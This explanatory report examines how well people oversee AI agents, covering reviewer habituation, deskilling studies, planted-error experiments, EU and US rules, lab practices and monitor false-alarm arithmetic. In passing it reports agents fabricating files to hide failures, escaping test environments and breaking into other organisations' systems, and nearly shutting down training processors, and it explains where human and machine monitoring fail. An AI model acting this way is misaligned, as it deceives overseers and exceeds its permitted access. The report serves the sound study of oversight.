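Independent evidence comes from public software projects, where a person normally reviews each proposed change before it is added to the code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
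|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

When the researchers split each reviewer's history in half, approvals rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Nobody measured how many defects the approved changes contained.

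Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have become careless about agents' code in particular, or the agents may have improved. Researchers would need to check a sample of early and late approvals for bugs to separate these explanations.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence on skill decay comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without the software, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

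The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). If AI caused the fall, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in about one in every 17 patients examined. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind of loss.

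The review also points out that nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may have varied with the season. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less thoroughly because they were used to the software pointing things out. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers showed a similar effect within a single session.

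A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The main measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
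| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

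The trials' results may differ because the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI and had time to readjust, while the Polish centres had just made it part of routine practice. AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

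These studies measured how well doctors do the original task without the software, which is only part of what an overseer needs. None of them tested whether doctors became worse at catching the software's mistakes.

### Experiments with hidden errors

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that testers had refused.

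Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement. The drop of 12 percentage points is close to the average in Teichner's collection of experiments, but it removed most of the refusals because the testers started at only 17%. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

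The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so engineers working on a live system might do better. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that figure, we can't tell whether they failed to recognise danger or were willing to approve almost anything.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The company warned then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of important systems, but the later experiment suggests that such review may be rare.

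People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

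The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. Yan's comparisons imply that people who were asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60%, and the AI reviewer 54%. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people didn't examine the remaining prompts more carefully. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

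The gap between 60% in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's fits the older finding that people catch a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. But the two studies also used different people, tasks and prompts. A proper test would keep these the same and vary only how often the agent does something wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when they try to check an agent's work and still miss the problem, which neither earlier experiment shows. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in two. Everyone had been warned that the test covered only basic functions.

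Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. They usually did some checking, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but they misread it in five of them.

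In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Asking overseers whether they have checked properly is therefore a poor safeguard.

Visible failures may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the finding needs to be replicated. Participants improved more clearly after they saw their results halfway through, fixing 51% of defects compared with 28% before, though practice may also have helped.

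Time pressure has received less attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops collected people's experiences and did not compare time limits. None of these experiments varied participants' sleep or the time of day they worked, so they can't show whether an AI overseer does worse at 4 a.m., as an air traffic controller might.

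### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems reinforce each other. An overseer needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to recognise a mistake. Working with agents weakens all three, because people approve long runs of routine actions and no longer do the underlying work. Overseers then approve more than they should, and developers may train the next version of the agent on those approvals.

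A tired user may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if the developer doesn't intend this, and the next user will have less reason to stop and think. An agent could also learn which failures people rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from users, for instance by fabricating files.

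The evidence for each link varies.

| Link in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People approve agents' actions without enough scrutiny | Planted commands (Anthropic) and hidden defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Measured in tests |
| Scrutiny falls as approvals accumulate | Fewer refusals late in sessions (Anthropic); fewer comments on code (Yu and colleagues) | Measured, but other explanations remain |
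| Using AI weakens unaided skill | A fall in Poland, none in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | Measured, with conflicting results |
| Lost skill makes people miss more of an agent's errors | Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17% (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Inferred from differences between people |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | Users prefer AI models that flatter them (Mitchell and colleagues) | Inferred from related research |

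The slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" combines two effects, tired attention and lost skill. The colonoscopy studies are relevant only to lost skill, and the doctors in them used an AI aid rather than supervising an agent.

The training loop is the most original part of the argument and the least tested. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. They show that developers commonly train models on human feedback, but not that developers treat a click on a permission prompt as a sign of good work. Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a model, one on approvals given early in people's sessions and the other on approvals given late. If the argument is right, fresh reviewers should miss more errors in the second copy's work.

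### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will find it harder to adapt to AI agents than they did to search engines. A search engine offers results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, which they consider more demanding. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Dissanayake's participants improved after one round of feedback, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss. In support of Mitchell and colleagues, though, experience with AI agents didn't make Dissanayake's participants any better at finding defects, so practice without feedback may not be enough.

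Some of the evidence is weak because it doesn't measure how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. It includes personal accounts by people who found supervising AI tedious, and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people often don't read explanations closely and may trust a system more because it provides them. Dissanayake's results support this reply, since some participants had the decisive evidence on their screens and misread it. The reply is less persuasive against tools that do the checking themselves, because in Anthropic's experiment a second model caught far more than people did. Mitchell and colleagues also propose automatic checks, but they say little about what the human should still do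 when the automatic reviewer is much better.

Others expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this depends on, and that laws already require oversight. The first point is sound, since Anthropic says auto mode stopped one of its agents from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training other models. The legal point is weaker, because a law can require human oversight without making it effective.

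They also argue that training on users' preferences can't replace oversight, since people may prefer agreeable systems that discourage scrutiny. They add that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models, which leaves humans less able to correct mistakes. But that change would also weaken the training loop they describe, because the model would learn from fewer careless human approvals.

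### Measuring and protecting an overseer's attention

Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how long people spend on reviews. A reviewer who takes less and less time while approving just as much may have stopped reading. In Dissanayake's study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference is time spent on the repair, so the difference exaggerates how well review time predicts detection.

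Elapsed time can be even more misleading. Yu's reviewers commented less over time, yet their median time to respond to a change rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because changes sat in a queue. Reviewers who know that their employer is timing them can also leave the window open and do something else.

Monitoring software that counts time without typing as idleness could penalize the more careful workers. Participants who fixed hidden defects went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed them, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups, so there is little reason to collect such intrusive data.

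A falling rate of disagreement with the AI could be another warning sign, but the rate also falls when the AI improves. Staff with a target for rejections could meet it by refusing harmless actions. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect long runs of approvals by one reviewer. This check is harder to game and would also show whether the approvals were justified.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure how often people catch them. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Anthropic's experiment shows that the same method works for people supervising AI agents, at least for measuring a large group. Judging one person takes many trials, because someone who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate of anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

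Staff might learn to recognise planted errors or warn each other about them. They could also catch every planted error by rejecting anything unusual, so employers need to count false alarms too. Planting errors makes errors more common, which may keep people alert. That would be useful, but the measured catch rate would then overstate the share of unplanted errors people catch. Planted errors must also be harmless if someone approves them.

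Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They want missed errors to lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. If employers punish people instead, staff have a reason to hide mistakes, as the guards at Peach Bottom did. Employers could reduce this risk by reporting results for teams and showing each person's scores only to that person.

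Older experiments, including Mackworth's, provide good support for breaks, but none of the AI studies described here tested them. A mandatory break also achieves little if the agent keeps working during it, because the overseer then has to hurry through the approvals that have piled up.

Rotating people between tasks also has some support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people monitoring an automated system noticed more of its failures after doing the task by hand for a while. Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how many of an agent's changes any one person reviews. But a new reviewer knows less about the project, and each change of reviewer requires a handover. A company could also satisfy a rotation rule by moving people between equally monotonous approval queues.

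Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting the number of reviews to the overseer's workload. Their example is a submarine, where the system would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as depth and nearby vessels, without body sensors. At busy times it would handle more of the minor alerts itself, but it would still send the crew occasional cases to keep them in practice. They say it is a hypothesis that such data can predict poor reviewing.

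Regular work without AI is the remedy closest to the one Bainbridge proposed. The Norwegian results are compatible with skills surviving or recovering when people work unaided, but the trial had no group that went without such practice. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some staff to one unaided day a week and later comparing how many planted errors each group catches. The unaided work would have to include difficult cases, since staff under pressure to produce more would be tempted to save the easy ones for that day.

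## What AI laws and laboratories have adopted

Reactor operators must rest between shifts and pass a practical test every year. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois set similar requirements for people who supervise AI systems. Lawmakers have borrowed more from older industries' rules on reporting accidents and stopping dangerous processes.

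### How the lessons reached AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018), a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argued that people always use AI within some organisation, so in dangerous work the organisation has to be as reliable as the software. He made an early and direct case for adopting the habits that researchers had found in high-reliability organisations, such as studying near misses, practising for surprises and letting anyone halt operations.

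He also argued that nobody should use AI where the people around it can't handle its mistakes. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events. The software correctly picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and gave 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alerts were wrong. Officers at an event can check each match before acting, but an officer with a body camera can't do so while confronting someone believed to be armed, even though the software may be just as accurate.

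Dietterich's boldest proposal was that AI should monitor the human team for complacency and reduced attention, and have the power to stop work when it found them. This would require a reliable measure of attention, which does not yet exist for this kind of work. Eye movements and heart measurements did not provide one in Dissanayake's experiment. A system that stopped work whenever someone appeared bored would add more false alarms.

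*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 post on the online forum LessWrong, is more skeptical. Controllers and nurses repeat roughly the same work and usually find out quickly when it goes wrong, but AI researchers may not discover a flaw in a model for months. The post suggests that AI research is more like designing a new aircraft than flying one or directing air traffic.

One reader replied that most of the practices would not transfer. Checklists help pilots and surgeons because people understand those jobs well enough to know what to check. If an AI company adopts an expensive practice that doesn't fit its work, staff may follow it only superficially and get used to breaking their own rules, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. The reader still thought protected reporting was worth copying, and pointed out that airliners carry enough crew to cope with a sudden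 rise in workload.

These doubts apply more to researchers than to overseers. A programmer who approves the deletion of the wrong files may find out within minutes, and a company can stage that mistake as easily as Anthropic planted its dangerous commands. An overseer who approves code with a subtle defect gets feedback much more slowly, and would need planted errors or later inspections to learn how well they are doing.

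The idea reached US policy discussions through a series of workshops. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records them. At a session in June 2024, Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation, suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks for AI. David Bates of Harvard worried that people would watch AI less closely as it became more accurate. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a study in which automation left fewer people with enough experience to know when and how to step in.

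Another speaker, Cristina Banks, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. Staff then handled difficult calls without a break and became more stressed and anxious. Overseers could face the same problem if software clears every routine approval and sends them only the hard ones. The workshop's record contains individual speakers' opinions and examples, so it is evidence of experts' concerns but not of which practices work.

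Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, tried to make the requirement for human oversight more precise. They use "control" for measures that prevent a failure before or while a system runs, such as a programmer refusing a dangerous command. They use "oversight" mainly for policy and for reviews after the event. A manager who studies last month's logs, for example, can prevent only future failures.

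Human control can fail because of alert fatigue, boredom or loss of skill, among other causes, so having a human involved doesn't prove that a risk has been reduced. A company should therefore explain which risk a human reviewer is meant to reduce, what would make the review fail and when someone will check that it works.

They also suggest a rough measure, which multiplies the share of cases reviewed by the share of problems detected and the share of detected problems that someone corrects. Suppose people review every command, refuse 13.6% of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and every refusal works. The result is 1 × 0.136 × 1, or about 14%, but a company that reported only the share of cases reviewed could claim complete human review.

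### The older practices and their nearest AI equivalents

| Practice | Example from an older field | Nearest AI rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on hours | Reactor operators may work 16 hours in any 24 and 72 in seven days | None specific to overseers | Ordinary employment law applies |
| Fitness for duty | Nuclear plants assess staff who seem too tired to work safely | None; the AI Act requires "support" for overseers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
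| Licensing and retesting | Reactor operators need a licence for their plant and take a practical test each year | AI Act, Article 26: overseers need competence and training, but no test | Postponed to the same dates |
| Simulator drills | Reactor crews rehearse serious faults every year or two | None in the AI Act; Anthropic's 2025 policy promised incident exercises | Voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Nuclear plants must report scrams and other events | AI Act, Article 73, and state laws | In force in California; New York starts in January 2027; EU position unclear for high-risk systems |
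| Confidential near-miss reporting | NASA collects reports from pilots and controllers, who get some protection from penalties | California protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous channel | In force, but not designed for everyday mistakes |
| Alarm-quality targets | Process industries aim for about one alarm every ten minutes | AI Act, Article 15: developers must state a system's accuracy | Postponed, with no limit on false alarms |
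| Peer review | INPO teams visit each nuclear plant about every two years | Illinois requires annual independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| Authority to stop | Reactor operators can shut down the reactor | AI Act, Article 14: a stop button or similar procedure | Legal duty postponed; OpenAI has its own halt system |

The table compares AI with the best practice in an older field, which makes the older fields look better than they are. Intensive care would have several gaps of its own, such as the lack of a national limit on senior doctors' hours.

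### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software for sorting job applications, scoring exams or controlling critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when they behave abnormally, override their output and stop them safely.

The article also requires the developer to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This requirement comes directly from research on operators, but awareness may not change much. Dissanayake's participants knew that the supplied test covered only basic functions but still left most of the hidden defects in place.

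Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital could meet this requirement with a doctor at the end of a long night shift, because the article doesn't mention rest, workload or repeated testing.

The Act's most specific staffing rule covers software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This would help with the false alarms Dietterich described if the second person checks the match.

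None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. They will start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

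The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Developers therefore still lack an official standard for showing that people can oversee a system effectively.

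The duties will also not cover many systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities will have to make theirs comply by August 2030. A general coding agent isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so Article 14 will not usually protect a programmer who clicks through its permission prompts.

The amending law also weakened a broader training duty that was already in force. Employers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who used AI understood it well enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that they now only have to support the development of that understanding and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

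Lawmakers argued that strict training duties didn't suit every organisation and particularly burdened small ones. That is reasonable for a shop whose staff use a chatbot to write advertisements, but it would be a poor reason to skip testing people who oversee medical or industrial systems. Article 26 will still require those overseers to be competent, but nobody will have to measure their competence.

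### Incident reports in Europe

Article 72 of the AI Act requires developers to keep collecting data on how their high-risk systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner if someone dies or critical infrastructure is badly disrupted.

It is unclear how much force Articles 72 and 73 have now. The postponement covers only the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26, so *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert tracker, treats Articles 72 and 73 as having applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, and a developer could argue that it has nothing to report on until they take effect.

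Official guidance is also late. The Commission consulted on guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published a final version by the time the amending law appeared in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires is due by September 2027.

Even when Article 73 fully applies, it will leave out most near misses. An event counts as serious only if it leads to harm, such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. If an overseer stops a dangerous action just in time, the developer does not have to report it. The FAA's records of operational errors have the same gap.

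Under separate rules, companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

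By November 2026, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews described the affair as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU AI Act. If they are right, the Act could fail to cover accidents at the stage when developers know least about a model.

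### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets clearer reporting deadlines. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Most of the events covered by SB 53 involve actual harm, but one kind is closer to a near miss. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This goes further than Article 73, although it covers the model's behaviour and not mistakes by the people overseeing it.

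SB 53 also has whistleblower provisions, which protect employees who report serious dangers and require the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. A pilot can report their own small mistake to NASA in confidence and may avoid a penalty, but SB 53 gives no such protection to a reviewer who approved a bad command because they were tired. The developer is therefore less likely to hear about the lapses that come before a serious incident.

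New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, The Paypers reported in November 2026. The short deadline will help officials respond, but a company may not know within three days whether an inattentive reviewer contributed to the incident. Air accident investigators often need months to determine whether inattention played a part.

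Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. Its SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The audits are the closest legal equivalent to INPO's visits, but INPO's teams include people who do the same job at other plants, and they watch operators at work. An audit that only compares documents with a company's published policy would reveal little about how attentive the company's reviewers are.

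### What the laboratories do themselves

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several controls similar to those in nuclear plants. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

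OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That target is unusually precise, but it covers only the last step, after someone or something has noticed the problem, decided that it is serious and given the order. At Reagan National, the controller responded to the conflict alert in about six seconds, and the aircraft still collided. A company could measure how quickly it can stop a runaway agent by timing an unannounced drill from the first warning sign.

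The same document introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear operators in Britain have long had to write them. A nuclear safety case includes estimates of how often people will fail at important actions, so an AI safety case that relies on human review should also estimate how often reviewers miss problems. The Halden study suggests that companies should measure this rate in realistic tests, since experts' predictions of how often crews would fail varied widely.

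The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework do not set a minimum detection rate for human reviewers, limit their hours or require regular tests of their skill. They mainly describe dangerous capabilities that a model might develop and the safeguards each capability would require.

The policies contain some related practices. Anthropic promised to run exercises to prepare for incidents such as the theft of a model, and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. Google DeepMind proposed using software to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, a form of peer review that examined the models but not the people who supervise them.

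Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is the best published measurement of reviewers by a laboratory, though it was product research rather than a routine safety check. The company responded to the poor result by handing most approvals to a second model. A nuclear plant whose operators missed 86% of planted faults would have to take them off duty and retrain them. Anthropic could not do that with its customers, but it could repeat the test on its own staff and publish the results.

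European officials have started to take advice from older industries on how AI companies should organise risk management. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models requires signatories to make named groups responsible for managing risks and for checking that work, provide enough staff and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. The measures should make it harder for a warning to get lost between departments, as the proposals to move the Reagan National helicopter route apparently did. They don't cover whether the person who should raise the warning is alert.

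### Possible reasons for the gaps

No single examination would suit everyone who oversees AI, because their jobs differ. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs as they appear, developers who look for problems across many outputs, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. In a hospital, these might be a radiologist, a software engineer and a safety officer.

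This rules out a general licence for AI overseers, but the older fields don't issue general licences either. A reactor operator's licence covers one plant, and US controllers certify separately on each position. A hospital could certify radiologists to supervise one scanning tool by testing them on past scans with known errors. The argument against licensing overseers is stronger for general-purpose agents, which may do tasks as different as writing code and booking travel.

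The speed at which AI agents change is a better reason for the lack of licences. A developer may update an agent several times a year, and each version can fail in new ways, so an overseer licensed like a nuclear plant operator would be supervising a changed system before the next test. Airlines partly address this problem by giving pilots extra training when the differences between two aircraft matter. An AI company could retest overseers only when a new version makes different kinds of mistakes, but it would first have to find out what those mistakes are.

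However, rapid change can't explain why nobody limits reviewers' hours or checks whether they are fit for duty. The body clock affects people supervising a model at 4 a.m. whether or not the model is new, so regulators could set a minimum rest period without knowing anything about the software.

They might reasonably want evidence first. No published study shows how the error rate of a person overseeing AI changes during a night shift, and regulators have little information on exposure, such as the number of actions reviewed or hours worked. Suppose one company reports four incidents in a billion agent actions and another reports two in 100 million. The second has fewer incidents but five times the rate. California's incident reports don't have to include the total number of actions, so officials can't calculate the rate.

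The companies are in a better position than the FAA was in the 1990s because their software can record every prompt, how long a person took to answer it and how many prompts that person had already seen that day. Finding the errors that reviewers missed is harder, because it requires planted errors or a second check. Outsiders know so little because they lack exposure data, but that is a weak excuse for a company that already has the logs.

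Competition and legal risk may explain some of this silence. Manheim and Homewood argue that companies have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them. A test showing that staff approve a majority of dangerous actions could help a competitor win customers or a claimant win a lawsuit. Anthropic did publish such a result, but the result also supported the case for the product it was introducing.

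Sharing bad news was easier for the US utilities that set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) than it is for AI developers. Most utilities had a regional monopoly, so a frank report didn't send customers to a competitor, and each was partly liable for a large accident at another's plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no comparable arrangement for sharing liability. They do share the risk that one company's accident will turn the public against them all.

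Regulators can limit working hours in a competitive industry by applying the limits to every company, as they do with airline pilots' flying hours. If each AI company fears that resting its reviewers will put it behind, a common rule would remove most of that disadvantage, though companies in countries without such a rule would still have an advantage.

AI governance may also be young. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom in 1987, but plants did not have to comply with enforceable limits on operators' hours until 2009. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its first oversight duties start in December 2027, about three and a half years later. That is a short wait compared with the nuclear industry's 22 years, but AI systems change far more in three years than nuclear plants did between 1987 and 2009.

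### Whether machine monitors make human limits less important

Some companies may see little point in rules for reviewers whom software will soon replace, and may expect better monitoring software to improve safety more than better-rested reviewers would. In Anthropic's experiment, the second model stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Software also doesn't get tired at night or lose concentration after 50 prompts, and it can keep up with an agent that works too fast for people to follow.

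The argument is convincing for routine approvals, but someone usually still has to deal with what the monitor flags. Suppose 100 of an agent's million actions are dangerous. A monitor that catches 89% of them, as Anthropic's did in that experiment, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones would send reviewers 89 dangerous actions and about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

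Reviewers now have about 5,100 actions to check instead of a million, but they are again looking for a rare signal among many false alarms, like the nurses in San Francisco. If they approve half of the dangerous actions they review, the system stops about 45 of the 100 dangerous actions, whereas the monitor alone would have stopped 89.

The company could avoid this by blocking every flagged action and not letting a reviewer overrule the monitor. A coding agent can often find another way to do its task, so a false alarm does little harm. Bainbridge recommended the same approach for industrial processes that people can stop simply and cheaply. It would be much more dangerous in intensive care, where the blocked action might be an urgent change to a patient's drugs.

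People would also have to find out what the monitor misses. In the example, 11 dangerous actions go through unflagged, and a reviewer who sees only flagged actions will never learn about them. A monitor built from a similar model may share the agent's blind spots. Dietterich recommended combining different kinds of model for this reason, but someone still has to test whether the combination works.

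Specialists can test a monitor during the day, take as long as they need and ask a colleague to repeat a doubtful check, so a lapse of attention matters less than it would in approving the monitor's flags. But they need enough skill to recognise a mistake that two AI systems have missed. If companies hand routine reviewing to software, limits on hours may become less important for most staff, while regular practice and testing may become more important for the few who check the monitors.
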